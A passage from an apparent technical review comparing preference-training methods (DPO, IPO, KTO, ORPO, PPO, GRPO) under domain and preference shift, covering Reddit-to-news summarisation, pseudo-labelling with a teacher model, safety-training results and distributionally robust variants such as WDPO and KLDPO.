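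The news score on Llama varied across the three kinds of SFT by only 2 points for PPO and 4 for GRPO, but by nearly 12 for DPO. This fits Xu and colleagues' finding that PPO depends less on the reference policy. But here DPO also gained the most from a good reference policy. DPO would give the best result for a developer who has news summaries for SFT, but without them all three methods would get about the same news score.

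It is unclear why news-only SFT was weak on Llama. DPO, KTO and ORPO all finished within about 2 points of the news SFT model on both Reddit and news, so they had learned almost nothing from the Reddit pairs. Their news summaries also matched the SFT model's on all three diversity scores, to two decimal places. One possible cause is that news SFT moved the model too far from the labelled Reddit summaries, as Xu and colleagues' account would predict.

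Distance from the preference data can't explain both models' results. After news SFT, DPO raised OLMo's Reddit score by 51 points, to 91.0%, but after Reddit SFT, when the reference policy should have been closest to the labelled summaries, DPO had no effect. Each setting had one training run, so some of these differences may come from failed runs rather than from the SFT data.

PPO on OLMo stayed at about 42% to 43% on news regardless of the SFT data, so its low sensitivity there reflects how little it improved the model. GRPO gained 13 points from mixed SFT.

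The comparison also does not test whether PPO could do better by training on unlabelled news articles with a reward model built from human judgements of Reddit summaries, an option that only reinforcement learning offers. It pairs Reddit reward models with Reddit preference training, and uses news prompts in the reinforcement-learning stage only with a reward model trained on artificial news pairs.

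### The order of the stages

On Llama, Karouzos and colleagues also fine-tuned on the two domains one after the other:

| SFT stages | Reddit, SFT only | News, SFT only | Reddit, after DPO | News, after DPO |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reddit | 59.6% | 36.1% | 89.9% | 58.1% |
| News | 66.2% | 54.9% | 67.8% | 56.8% |
| News, then Reddit | 67.2% | 56.4% | 91.9% | 65.6% |
| Reddit, then news | 61.0% | 35.2% | not run | not run |
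| Both, mixed | 61.6% | 57.3% | 87.7% | 68.5% |

They conclude that developers should fine-tune on the target domain first, because learning its style early gives the model a foundation, while adapting to news late damages the summarising skills learned on Reddit. But the model fine-tuned on Reddit and then on news scored slightly higher on Reddit than the one fine-tuned on Reddit alone, so adapting to news late does not seem to have damaged those skills.

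The second stage seems to have had almost no effect. In both domains, each two-stage model scored within 2 points of the model that had only the first stage. Oddly, SFT on news summaries raised the untrained model's news score by 39 points but barely changed the score of a model already trained on Reddit summaries. The cause could be a fault in how the second stage was set up or a real difference in how easily the two models learn, so the result is weak evidence for any rule about the order of the stages.

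Adding a Reddit stage after fine-tuning on news barely changed the model's quality before DPO, but after DPO the model with the extra stage was 24 points better on Reddit and 9 points better on news. A short SFT stage on the source domain may bring the reference policy close enough to the labelled summaries for DPO to learn from them, even when the judge scores the fine-tuned models about the same. That would agree with Xu and colleagues, but OLMo's results are still evidence against it.

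### Forum answers and harmful requests

In the move from engineering to cooking questions, SFT on cooking answers alone raised Llama's cooking score from 60.1% with engineering SFT to 64.9%, and OLMo's from 64.4% to 66.7%. The models then went through preference training on engineering pairs:

| Preference training after SFT on cooking answers | Llama, cooking | OLMo, cooking |
| --- | --- | --- |
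| None | 64.9% | 66.7% |
| DPO | 64.7% | 58.2% |
| KTO | 58.3% | 54.7% |
| ORPO | 54.9% | 60.1% |
| PPO | 65.1% | 65.5% |
| GRPO | 62.2% | 63.5% |

No objective improved the cooking score meaningfully, and several undid the benefit of SFT. On Llama, PPO and DPO both kept the benefit. On OLMo, PPO kept about half of it, while DPO lost over 8 points. This is one of the few results in the study that favours reinforcement learning under shift, but PPO still wasn't useful here, because it also lowered both models' scores on engineering, the domain that supplied its labels. A developer who had cooking answers but only engineering preferences would have done as well by stopping after SFT.

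The judge instructed to look for a cook's style rated DPO higher after mixed SFT than after engineering SFT, 60.9% to 57.6%. The ordinary judge ranked them the other way, with 58.8% after mixed SFT and 61.5% after engineering SFT. The answers to the turkey question also moved toward a cook's style. After mixed SFT, the DPO model explained that the vegetables make a good base for stock and gravy. After cooking-only SFT, it described mirepoix, the French mixture of carrots, celery and onions, and advised the user never to baste a turkey. Neither answer addresses whether string beans would work.

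In the safety test, SFT sometimes lowered scores. KTO without SFT scored 70.5% on violent requests with Llama and 76.5% with OLMo. With SFT on both kinds of harmful request, those scores fell to 64.1% and 65.0%, and with SFT on violent requests alone, they fell to 60.9% and 59.3%. The dataset's labels mark which of two answers is safer, but the safer answer can still be harmful, so SFT on these answers may teach some harmful behaviour. The safety test therefore supports mixed SFT over target-only SFT, but for KTO it supports skipping SFT altogether.

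### Pseudo-labelling

When no human preferences exist for the target domain, a developer can have a stronger model produce them. Karouzos and colleagues did this in four steps:

1. They took the unlabelled target prompts, such as the 287,000 news articles, along with the human answer that came with each one.
2. A teacher model, Llama 3.3 70B, wrote three answers to each prompt.
3. They paired each of the teacher's answers with the human answer, marking the teacher's as chosen and the human's as rejected. Nobody compared the two answers in each pair.
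4. They ran SFT on the teacher's answers and then preference training on the pairs. KTO used the answers singly, and PPO and GRPO used a reward model trained on the pairs.

They also repeated the offline runs with 10% of the artificial data. The win rates on news were:

| Training on teacher data | Llama | Llama, 10% of the data | OLMo | Semantic diversity, Llama |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
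| SFT only | 83.4% | 83.7% | 70.5% | 0.07 |
| SFT, then DPO | 78.5% | 77.1% | 72.3% | 0.07 |
| SFT, then KTO | 83.0% | 84.4% | 70.2% | 0.07 |
| SFT, then ORPO | 82.4% | 82.6% | 71.5% | 0.08 |
| SFT, then PPO | 61.4% | not run | 60.9% | 0.22 |
| SFT, then GRPO | 80.2% | not run | 68.9% | 0.25 |

These are the highest news scores in the study, and nearly all of the gain came from SFT. DPO lowered Llama's score by 5 points and raised OLMo's by 2. The method works mainly by training the student to imitate the teacher, so the results provide little evidence about which preference objective works best in a new domain.

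Training on a tenth of the data, about 29,000 articles, worked just as well on news. With batches of 128, one pass over them takes only about 220 updates, so the student needed very little training to pick up whatever the judge liked in the teacher's summaries. A developer could therefore run the large model on only a tenth as many articles.

#### Whether the domain or the teacher matters

The gain could come from the teacher's better writing or from training on news. To separate the two, Karouzos and colleagues also had the teacher summarise Reddit posts, and trained Llama on those:

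| Teacher's summaries of | Training | Win rate on Reddit | Win rate on news |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reddit posts | SFT | 72.4% | 44.2% |
| Reddit posts | SFT, then DPO | 90.5% | 62.9% |
| News articles | SFT | 95.7% | 83.4% |
| News articles | SFT, then DPO | 95.8% | 78.5% |

For DPO, using the teacher's Reddit summaries instead of human Reddit data raised the news score by 5 points, and using the teacher's news summaries added another 16. Karouzos and colleagues conclude that most of the benefit comes from domain relevance.

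The Reddit scores don't fit the conclusion that the training domain is what matters. After SFT, the model trained on the teacher's Reddit summaries scored 72.4% on Reddit, while the model trained on its news summaries scored 95.7%. Data volume is an unlikely cause, because training on 10% of the news data was enough to reach 92.8% on Reddit. The two sets of teacher data therefore differ in more than their domain. The news summaries may have been longer or more consistent in style, which would make them easier to learn from and more likely to score well with the judge.

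#### Loss of variety

After SFT on the teacher's news summaries, 16 summaries of the same article had nearly the same meaning. Semantic diversity was 0.07, compared with 0.46 after Reddit SFT and 0.31 after mixed SFT, and syntactic diversity fell from 0.86 after Reddit SFT to 0.51. Logical diversity also fell, to 0.88, which Karouzos and colleagues take as a sign that the summaries are more consistent with the article, although similar summaries can all contain the same error.

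The student learned its stock template, beginning "The article discusses", from the teacher, which used it in 10.5% of its own summaries. The student applied it to a travel piece about the Greek island of Kefalonia and to a column on video technology in football. The model trained on Reddit preferences had opened its Kefalonia summary with the novel set there and its football summary with Frank Lampard's disallowed goal.

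GRPO kept more of the variety (semantic diversity 0.25), and its win rate was only 3 points below the SFT model's. It is the best of the pseudo-labelled runs for a developer who wants both variety and a high win rate. Mixed SFT followed by DPO had similar variety (0.21) without a teacher model, but its win rate was 12 points lower than GRPO's.

#### A conflict over PPO

The first version of the study by Karouzos and colleagues contains conflicting results for pseudo-labelled PPO on Llama. The text gives a Reddit win rate of 31.87% and a gap of −29.55, and includes a warning that pseudo-labelling with online reinforcement learning can cause failures across domains. The table gives 71.87% and a gap of 10.45. Both sets of figures imply the same news score, 61.42%, so only the Reddit score is in conflict, probably because of one mistyped digit. The latest version keeps the gap of 10.45 and drops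 the warning, which suggests that the table was right.

PPO still did badly with the artificial pairs. It started from an SFT model that won 83.4% of comparisons on news and ended 22 points lower. GRPO used the same kind of reward model and lost only 3 points, so the pairs alone can't explain PPO's drop. A more likely cause is PPO's instability, which Karouzos and colleagues cite to explain its Reddit results.

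### The human answer as loser and opponent

Pseudo-labelling uses the human summary as the rejected answer in training, so the model learns to write less like it. The test then compares the model's summaries with human ones. The test articles are new to the model, so it can't have memorised the answers, but training rewards the same contrast that the test measures, the teacher's style over the human's.

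Karouzos and colleagues justify marking the teacher's news summaries as chosen by citing GPT-5-nano's 96.5% preference for them. GPT-5-nano also scored the finished models, so a student that copied the teacher perfectly would score about 96.5% whether or not readers liked its summaries.

The rejected answers can't be the main cause of the high scores, because SFT doesn't use them and it produced the highest score on Llama. The objection therefore applies mostly to the judge's preferences. It also affects the comparison with ordinary news SFT, which trains the model to imitate the human summaries. Perfect imitation would win only about 50% of comparisons against those summaries, and Llama's 54.9% after news SFT is close to that. Part of the 28-point lead of pseudo-labelled SFT over news SFT therefore comes from using the human summaries as the opponent.

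Using the human answers as rejected responses also conflicts with the aim of adapting to the domain. The human news summaries are the only examples in the data of how the newspapers summarise their own stories, so a developer who wants that style would be training the model away from it. Karouzos and colleagues acknowledge that the student picks up the teacher's style rather than the domain's conventions. A fairer test would have human judges compare the pseudo-labelled model directly with the mixed-SFT DPO model. The study's human check covered only forum answers.

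On cooking questions, the pseudo-labelled Llama models scored higher under the judge that expects a cook's style. DPO's score rose from 75.5% to 79.0%, while most of the other models lost points. This is some evidence that the teacher's answers suit the domain, although the same judge model gave both scores. OLMo benefited less, as its pseudo-labelled SFT model scored 66.7% on cooking, the same as after SFT on human answers.

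The safety results don't depend on the choice of opponent, because a moderation tool scores each answer without a reference. Pseudo-labelled SFT raised OLMo's safety score on violent requests from 48.2% to 95.6%, using answers from a teacher instructed to decline harmful requests and offer alternatives. KTO and ORPO kept the score above 95%, but DPO reduced it to 63.1%, even though the chosen answers were the teacher's safe ones. This resembles the loss of refusals that Razin and colleagues traced to likelihood displacement, but the scores alone can't confirm the cause. The models with high scores may also be too cautious, which the moderation tool can't detect.

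### Pipelines for specialist models

Developers of specialist models make the same choices about SFT, but they rarely isolate its effect. *Fixing It in Post* (2025) comes closest, though for general-purpose data. It reports that Llama models fine-tuned on TuluTalk, a mixture of two public instruction datasets, did better than models fine-tuned on either dataset alone, and still did after DPO. If this held generally, a developer could choose the SFT data by comparing SFT models, which takes far less compute than running DPO on each. OLMo is a counterexample. Its SFT models scored within about 2 points of each other on news, but after DPO they ranged from 41.7% to 66.9%.

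*StatLLaMA* (Zeng and Huang, 2026) compares three starting points for a statistics assistant built from Llama 3.2 3B: the base model, the base model after SFT on about 115,000 general instructions, and Meta's own instruction-tuned version. Zeng and Huang continued each one with some combination of training on statistics texts, SFT on statistics and mathematics problems, and preference training. Neither version of the base model developed useful statistical reasoning, and no later stage fixed this. Only the instruction-tuned model became a good specialist.

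Karouzos and colleagues deliberately used base models in their news experiments, but many developers start from an instruction-tuned model, which has already been through SFT and usually preference training on a wide range of prompts. Target-domain SFT may help such a model less, because it can already summarise news, or more, because it can learn the new domain faster. The news experiments don't show which is true.

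Zeng and Huang also compared DPO with GRPO and found that DPO gave better and more consistent results. Their preference pairs, which Gemini helped write, covered statistics and mathematics, the same subjects as most of their tests, so the comparison does not involve a shift between the preference data and the target domain. Their statistics test has only 287 questions, so a single score has a sampling error of up to 6 points either way. They warn that any further fine-tuning after preference training must be very light, or the model forgets what it has learned.

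A typical specialist pipeline runs SFT on the target domain and then DPO on preferences from another domain. This is the riskier order, which Karouzos and colleagues tested with news SFT followed by Reddit DPO. *Building Domain-Specific Small Language Models via Guided Data Generation* (2025) trained a 3-billion-parameter model for vehicle diagnostics on domain texts, then on domain question-and-answer data, and finally with DPO on UltraFeedback, a dataset of general chat preferences. The final model answered 397 of 876 multiple-choice questions correctly (45.3%). That score is for the whole pipeline, so it doesn't show whether the general preferences helped or hurt. The developers plan to repeat the DPO stage with preference pairs about vehicles.

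Other pipelines drop the separate SFT stage. The model in *Thomson* (2026) goes straight from continued pre-training to DPO, with an SFT component for tasks that need a particular output format. This is similar to ORPO, which combines SFT and preference losses. DPO runs first on mixed preference data and then on research tasks with up to 64,000 tokens of context, and the resulting model is the starting point for reinforcement learning. *RedOne 2.0* (2025), on models for social networking services, replaces the usual sequence of SFT and preference training with three stages built around reinforcement learning. Its designers argue that general-purpose methods underuse specialist knowledge.

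## IPO compared with DPO and its variants

Azar and colleagues designed IPO to overfit less than DPO on preference pairs whose labels all agree. Their own evidence was a small simulation, which *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) describes as a synthetic bandit experiment. The task was to choose among a few fixed options, with no language involved. Less overfitting might improve results on a new domain, but this needs its own test.

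Advice to practitioners about IPO goes further than the evidence supports. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends IPO when labels are noisy, when DPO's training loss nears zero while held-out results get worse, and when training takes several passes over the data, on the expectation that DPO will deteriorate after the first pass. It reports no experiment to support this advice, and its sample code makes only one pass. Broad comparisons often omit IPO. *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models* (2026), for example, covers DPO, GRPO, KTO, ORPO, PPO and SimPO.

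### Chat training tested on other tasks

In *Insights into Alignment*, Saeidi, Verma and colleagues (2024) ran an early comparison of DPO, IPO, KTO and CPO. CPO (contrastive preference optimization) removes the reference policy from DPO's loss and adds an SFT loss on the chosen answers. The team trained Mistral 7B on about 63,000 UltraFeedback pairs from three starting points: the base model, the base model after SFT on synthetic chat dialogues, and Mistral's own instruction-tuned version. Every method used β = 0.1 and one pass over the data. The table gives percentage scores on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods.

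| Starting model | Test | SFT, no preference training | DPO | IPO | KTO | CPO |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Base | GSM8K | 26.8 | 36.0 | 19.9 | 42.2 | 34.2 |
| Base | TruthfulQA | 43.7 | 51.2 | 52.3 | 53.0 | 50.0 |
| Base after SFT | GSM8K | 26.8 | 30.6 | 31.3 | 34.7 | 27.9 |
| Base after SFT | TruthfulQA | 43.7 | 44.8 | 41.4 | 45.9 | 45.1 |
| Instruction-tuned | GSM8K | 37.7 | 33.6 | 38.1 | 38.3 | 38.5 |
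| Instruction-tuned | TruthfulQA | 49.5 | 68.2 | 67.0 | 67.0 | 63.9 |

At most, this study tests distribution shift by accident. It trains on preference pairs from chat and evaluates mostly on benchmarks that are not chat, but it has no matching score on prompts similar to the training data. Multiple-choice tests also largely measure what the model knew before preference training.

IPO clearly failed only when trained without SFT, scoring 19.9% on GSM8K, 16 points behind DPO and below the SFT model, which every other method beat. Without SFT, IPO and DPO also did badly on the chat benchmark MT-Bench, where KTO and CPO roughly matched the SFT model. So IPO seems to need a good reference policy at least as much as DPO does. After SFT, IPO and DPO scored within a point of each other on GSM8K. Gaps under 3 or 4 points could be noise, since GSM8K has about 1,300 test problems.

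After SFT, DPO's scores on seven reasoning tests average 68.3, against a reported 67.2 for IPO. The study prints DPO's average as 65.6, which matches its average in a different table and was probably copied by mistake. On the instruction-tuned model, IPO had the highest MT-Bench score, 7.60 out of 10 against 7.51 for DPO and KTO, but with 160 questions that lead is too small to mean much.

All four methods scored best on MT-Bench with between 1,000 and 10,000 pairs, so IPO gained no more than the others from extra data. But in a single pass the model sees each pair only once, so DPO has little chance to overfit in the way IPO was designed to prevent.

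*InCo-DPO* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) also lists IPO as a baseline, with figures from earlier papers. IPO performed about as well as DPO on Llama 3 8B and worse on Gemma 2 9B, but both methods were trained on pairs of the model's own answers, so the comparison doesn't test distribution shift. The paper does test DPO under a shift in the answers. Training on pairs written by a much stronger model, Qwen2.5 72B, gave better results than training on the model's own answers for a lightly trained Mistral, but worse results for Llama 3 and Gemma 2. IPO's bounded margin might make it more tolerant of answers from other sources, and the same set-up could test that.

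### Labels that favour long summaries

Fisch, Zayats and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation*, tested IPO under a controlled shift in the labels. They trained a reward model on the Reddit summary comparisons and treated it as the true judge, or oracle. The oracle relabelled every pair and preferred the clearly longer summary in 61% of cases. They then built training sets of 30,000 pairs in which the longer summary won between 20% and 80% of the time. In the 80% set, length is more strongly linked to preference than it is in the oracle's labels overall. Each trained model's score was the oracle's average reward for its summaries of test posts, minus the average reward for the SFT model's summaries.

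Fisch and colleagues trained for 10,000 steps of 16 pairs, or more than five passes over the data, a regime in which IPO ought to help. They also tuned DPO and IPO over wide ranges, varying DPO's β from 0.01 to 100 and IPO's τ from 0.01 upwards. Their own method did about as well as both on unbiased data and significantly better on biased data.

Their method, reward model distillation, first trains a reward model on the biased pairs. It then trains the policy with a squared loss like IPO's, but takes the target from the reward model's scores:

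$$\Big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2) - \beta h(x,y_1,y_2)\Big)^2.$$

Fisch and colleagues point out that IPO is the special case of distillation in which every chosen answer has reward 1 and every rejected answer 0. *Margin Adaptive DPO* (2025) explains that IPO therefore sets the same target margin for every pair, which strengthens learning on pairs where the answers are nearly equal and weakens it on pairs where one is much better. Suppose a reward model scores two summaries 0.2 apart and another two 3 apart. With β = 0.1, distillation sets target margins of 2 and 30, while IPO with τ = 0.1 sets a target of 5 for both.

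This may be why IPO's limit doesn't protect it from biased labels. The limit restricts how strongly the model learns each label, but a label that reflects only length counts as much as one that reflects quality. A reward model can compare evidence across many pairs, although it also learns some of the length bias. To counter this bias, one variant uses five reward models trained on subsets with different degrees of bias.

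All the prompts in this experiment are Reddit posts, so it tests a shift in preferences rather than a change of domain. It also does not include a PPO run.

### Harmful requests from other datasets

Yang, Tao and colleagues (2026) report the most direct test of IPO on unfamiliar prompts in *Revisiting Robustness for LLM Safety Alignment via Selective Geometry Control*. They trained four models on PKU-SafeRLHF and tested them on harmful requests from Do-Not-Answer, HarmBench, HH-RLHF and SaladBench. The table gives the attack success rate, the share of answers that a safety classifier marked unsafe, averaged over two classifiers and the four test sets.

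| Training | Llama 3 8B | Qwen2.5 7B | Llama 3.2 3B | Pythia 2.8B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 46.3% | 23.0% | 46.5% | 52.3% |
| DPO | 22.9% | 14.4% | 8.6% | 41.2% |
| IPO | 20.4% | 14.0% | 8.5% | 42.6% |
| cDPO | 30.7% | 21.3% | 19.1% | 41.9% |
| rDPO | 4.0% | 3.2% | 3.3% | 39.7% |
| Dr.DPO | 2.1% | 1.1% | 1.2% | 23.9% |
| ShaPO | 1.4% | 0.4% | 0.6% | 7.7% |

ShaPO, the paper's proposed method, trains the model so that small changes to the weights most closely tied to safety do not raise the loss much. The row shown is for the version that needs no reward model. Dr.DPO is a distributionally robust version of DPO. cDPO and rDPO both assume that a fixed share of labels is wrong. cDPO trains toward a preference probability slightly below 100%, and rDPO subtracts part of the loss that the opposite label would give.

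IPO and DPO perform almost the same. IPO leads by 2.4 points on Llama 3 8B and by less than half a point on two other models, but it trails DPO on Pythia. The averages appear to weight larger test sets more heavily. A plain mean of the eight scores would put IPO 3.5 points ahead on Llama 3 8B, but most of that lead comes from HarmBench, which has only 200 prompts.

IPO looks slightly better when attack success rates on the unfamiliar sets are compared with those on familiar PKU-SafeRLHF prompts. On Llama 3 8B, the rate rose by 2.4 points for DPO and 0.2 for IPO on the unfamiliar sets. IPO's rise was smaller on all four models, though by less than 3 points each time. On three of them, IPO had a higher rate than DPO on familiar prompts, so its smaller rise only brought it about level with DPO.

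The other variants suggest that a finite margin is not what makes a model robust here. Like IPO, cDPO has a finite target, but it did worse than DPO on every model. rDPO's correction keeps pushing the margin up with a force that never fades to zero, and rDPO did far better than IPO on every model except Pythia. The models may simply have needed a stronger push towards refusal. Such a push would improve the attack success rate even if it caused needless refusals, because the metric doesn't count them.

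Yang, Tao and colleagues also flipped 10% to 40% of the training labels for the two smaller models, the kind of noise for which practitioners are advised to use IPO. They report that DPO's win rate fell sharply, and that the data-focused variants, in which they include IPO, lost less but still got notably worse under heavy noise.

### What β = 0.1 means for IPO

Yang, Tao and colleagues set β to 0.1 for every method, as Saeidi and colleagues did. This is a common choice for DPO, but in IPO it fixes the target margin at 5, and there is no reason to expect the best β for one loss to suit the other.

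With β = 0.1, IPO's target is 5, which may be too small for safety training. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* points out that a model can meet IPO's target and still favour the rejected answer. Suppose the reference policy's log-probability for a harmful reply is 20 higher than for the refusal. Meeting the target reduces this gap to 15, which leaves the harmful reply about three million times as likely as the refusal. With β = 0.01 the target is 50, which is enough to reverse the order.

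The target may also have had little effect. At a margin of 5, IPO's push has fallen to zero, while DPO's at β = 0.1 is still about three-quarters of its starting strength. If training had taken most pairs well past that margin, the two methods should have produced visibly different models, so their similar scores suggest that it did not. Another possibility is that the training code averages log-probabilities over an answer's tokens instead of summing them. The target of 5 would then apply to the per-token average, which would almost never reach it.

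Papers disagree on IPO's target margin. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) gives it as 1 in log-odds, whereas *Margin Adaptive DPO* gives $\beta h = 1/2$, in line with the original formulation. A reported β therefore doesn't fully specify an IPO run unless the paper also writes out the loss.

*Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF* (2024) helps to explain what β can and can't change. This paper solves IPO exactly for a simplified policy whose log-probabilities depend linearly on a fixed list of features of the answer. Measured from the reference policy's weights, the solution is

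$$\hat\theta = \frac{1}{2\beta}\,(X^\top X)^{-1} X^\top \mathbf{1},$$

where each row of $X$ holds the chosen answer's features minus the rejected answer's, and $\mathbf{1}$ is a column of ones. β only scales the result. It sets how far the weights move, and the preference pairs alone set the direction. The same is true of DPO under this policy whenever its optimum is finite. If the Reddit pairs teach the summariser something that also holds for news, a smaller β helps on both, but if they teach it a habit that suits only Reddit, a smaller β makes the news summaries worse. Real networks are not linear and real runs stop early, but the best β for a new domain still depends on how well the lesson transfers, and the source data can't reveal that.

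### Best settings and typical settings

Ahrabian, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *A Practical Analysis of Human Alignment with \*PO*, compared methods across many settings, whereas most papers compare only the best run of each. They trained Phi-3 Medium on SafeRLHF, tested it on HH-RLHF, and scored the answers with a public reward model from OpenAssistant. This deliberate distribution shift is fairly mild because the two datasets, though they draw their examples from different sources, share the aims of safety and helpfulness.

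They compared DPO, SimPO and a length-normalised DPO of their own, LN-DPO. DPO's implicit reward adds up over the tokens of an answer, so it varies more for long answers. LN-DPO uses the average per token instead. If $g(y)$ is the answer's log-probability ratio to the reference policy divided by its length in tokens, the loss is

$$-\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\,g(y_w) - g(y_l)\,]\big).$$

The grid had five values of β for DPO (0.01 to 0.5), six for LN-DPO (1.0 to 3.5), and 24 combinations of β and the target gap γ for SimPO. The search combined each of these with the same range of learning rates and with one or three passes over the data. The whole project took about 86,000 GPU hours.

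| Best run | DPO | LN-DPO | SimPO |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Win rate against the dataset's chosen answer | 77.1% | 77.7% | 79.5% |
| Win rate against the SFT model | 60.7% | 62.0% | 63.7% |
| Average answer length, tokens | 120 | 101 | 92 |
| KL divergence from the SFT model | 55.0 | 40.7 | 43.6 |

In experiments by Ahrabian and colleagues, the best DPO, LN-DPO and SimPO models earned average rewards within 0.05 points of each other, though DPO's answers were longer and strayed further from the SFT model. In direct comparisons, DPO's best model beat SimPO's on 47.5% of prompts, and its 75th-percentile run beat SimPO's on 44.3%. Many DPO runs never improved on the SFT model. Lower values of β gave DPO higher scores but also a wider spread, and β = 0.05 was the best compromise. SimPO and LN-DPO varied less across settings, and the team recommend SimPO as a starting point.

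SimPO had almost five times as many method-specific settings as DPO, which gives its best run an advantage. If the settings made no difference and scores varied only by chance, with a standard deviation of 2 points, the best of 24 runs would still beat the best of 5 by about 1.6 points on average. The 75th percentile is much less sensitive to grid size, so comparing 75th percentiles is fairer.

Average performance across hyperparameter settings is also more useful than the best run to a developer with no labels from the target domain. Ahrabian and colleagues could find the best run only because they had a judge for the HH-RLHF answers. Suppose method A wins 80%, 62%, 55%, 50% and 43% of comparisons on news under its five settings, and method B wins 74%, 72%, 70%, 69% and 65%. A's best run is 6 points better, but a developer who can't score news summaries has to pick a setting blindly, and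 would average 58% with A and 70% with B. Tuning on Reddit summaries helps only if the settings that work there also work on news. Fisch and colleagues found that the best β for DPO and the best τ for IPO both changed with the amount of length bias in the labels, so a developer who doesn't know the bias can't be sure of choosing the best values.

Ahrabian and colleagues did not run IPO, so its sensitivity in this kind of test is unknown. There is reason to expect it to be sensitive, because when IPO's margin is a sum over tokens, a target of 5 requires a large change to a one-word answer but only about 0.025 per token in a 200-token one. Length normalisation might help IPO for the same reason that it helped DPO.

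### The missing comparison with PPO

No published experiment appears to train IPO, DPO and PPO on the same preference pairs and then test all three on an unfamiliar domain. The experiments above compare IPO only with other offline objectives, and the main comparisons of DPO with PPO under shift leave IPO out. A ranking of the three would have to combine results from different models, datasets and judges.

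The Reddit-to-news test could fill the gap. All three methods would start from one SFT model trained on Reddit summaries, which would also serve as the reference policy. DPO, IPO and PPO's reward model would train on the same Reddit preference pairs. In the main comparison, PPO would train only on Reddit posts. A second PPO run could add unlabelled news articles to separate the effect of extra prompts from the effect of the objective.

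Setting β, τ and PPO's KL coefficient to the same value doesn't necessarily let the methods move equally far from the reference policy. The researchers should therefore try the same number of settings for each method, say five, and compare models that ended at a similar KL divergence from the reference policy. They would choose one setting per method using Reddit data alone and report its score on news, along with the spread of scores across all five settings. With three random seeds per setting, the four arms would take 60 runs.

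Testing IPO's original purpose also requires control over how often labellers agree. The oracle of Fisch and colleagues could provide this by turning each score gap into a probability and drawing labels at random. One dataset would have a single label per pair, so every pair would look unanimous, and another would have ten, so disagreement would be visible. Training on each for one, three and five passes would show whether IPO's advantage over DPO grows with repetition, and whether it is larger when the labels hide disagreement. News readers should then compare the summaries directly, at matched lengths, to avoid a model judge's bias towards long answers.

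## When the preferences themselves change

A summariser can handle new prompts well and still fail because its new readers want something else. Fisch and colleagues simulated a mild form of this by changing how often the longer summary was preferred. Others blend two known reward functions, and several have altered the DPO loss to prepare the model for preferences it hasn't seen.

### Blending two known rewards

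Jian and Yang blended two rewards as $\alpha r_1 + (1-\alpha) r_2$. Both come from a classifier of emotions in short social-media texts, where $r_1$ measures anger and $r_2$ measures fear. Training used α = 0.2, which favours fear, and testing used α = 0.8, which favours anger. Each prompt is the first four tokens of a text. The model generates eight continuations, and the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring form the preference pair.

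Suppose the combined reward puts weight α on anger and 1 − α on fear. One continuation scores 0.9 for fear and 0.3 for anger, and another scores 0.5 and 0.8. The first wins by 0.78 to 0.56 when α = 0.2, and the second wins by 0.74 to 0.42 when α = 0.8. A continuation that scores higher on both emotions wins at every α, so the number of flipped labels depends on how often the two rewards disagree as well as on the change in α.

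This shift may be smaller than it sounds. With Qwen 2.5 0.5B, DPO's accuracy fell only from 86.9% to 82.9%. If the test kept the same pairs and the label changes were unrelated to the model's mistakes, about 5% of the labels changed. A likely reason is that the best and worst of eight continuations often differ on both emotions, for example when one is anxious and angry and the other is cheerful.

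### Minimising the worst loss

Ordinary training minimises the average loss on the data. Distributionally robust optimisation assumes that the model's users may differ from the data, but only by a limited amount. The trainer defines a set $\mathcal{U}$ of distributions close to the training data, called the uncertainty set, and solves

$$\min_\theta \; \max_{P \in \mathcal{U}} \; \mathbb{E}_{z \sim P}\big[\ell(z;\theta)\big],$$

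where $z$ is a preference pair with its label and $\ell$ is the DPO loss on it. An imaginary adversary picks the distribution in the set on which the current model does worst, and training improves the model there. The radius ρ of the set says how large a shift the trainer wants to guard against.

The simplest uncertainty set varies only the mix of users. For the summariser whose users are 90% hobbyists and 10% lawyers, suppose the average loss is 0.3 on the hobbyists' pairs and 0.7 on the lawyers'. The loss in ordinary training is then 0.34. If the adversary may move up to 20 points of the mix, it raises the lawyers' share to 30% and the loss to 0.42. With no limit, it puts all the weight on the lawyers. Group robust preference optimization works this way, raising the weight of whichever group has the highest DPO loss. It needs a group label for each pair, and it can't help if preferences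 change within a group.

### WDPO and KLDPO

*Robust LLM Alignment via Distributionally Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (Xu, Vemuri and colleagues, 2025) removes the need for group labels. It puts the uncertainty set around the whole dataset, including prompts, answers and labels, and measures distance from the data in two ways.

KLDPO uses the KL divergence. A distribution has a finite KL divergence from a dataset only if it puts all its weight on the dataset's own examples, so the adversary can reweight the training pairs but not invent new ones. The worst reweighting has a simple approximate form:

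$$w_i \propto e^{\,\ell_i/\tau}, \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{KLDPO}} = \sum_i w_i\,\ell_i.$$

The temperature τ, which is unrelated to IPO's τ, sets how strongly the weights favour badly fitted pairs. Three pairs with losses of 0.2, 0.5 and 2.0 have an average loss of 0.9. With τ = 1, they get weights of 12%, 16% and 72%, and the weighted loss is 1.54. With τ = 0.1, the largest value in the team's tests on general benchmarks, almost all the weight goes to the worst pair. That pair may be a hard one that will matter to future users, or it may be mislabelled.

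WDPO uses the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far probability has to move. The adversary can therefore alter the training pairs slightly, not just reweight them. Solving this exactly is impractical for a language model, so the team add a penalty on the loss's sensitivity to small changes in the data:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{WDPO}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} + \rho\,\sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \big\lVert \nabla_{z_i}\,\ell_i \big\rVert^2}.$$

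The theorem behind this approximation assumes a radius that shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$ as the number of pairs $n$ grows, so it gives no guarantee for a shift of fixed size, such as the one from fear to anger.

KLDPO has a different limitation. It only reweights the training data, so if each pair appears once with one label, the uncertainty set cannot include the flipped labels that a change in preferences produces. The team's emotion test reduces this problem because it draws labels at random from the Bradley-Terry model. Some training pairs therefore have the label that someone who prefers anger would choose, and KLDPO can give those pairs more weight.

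### From fear to anger

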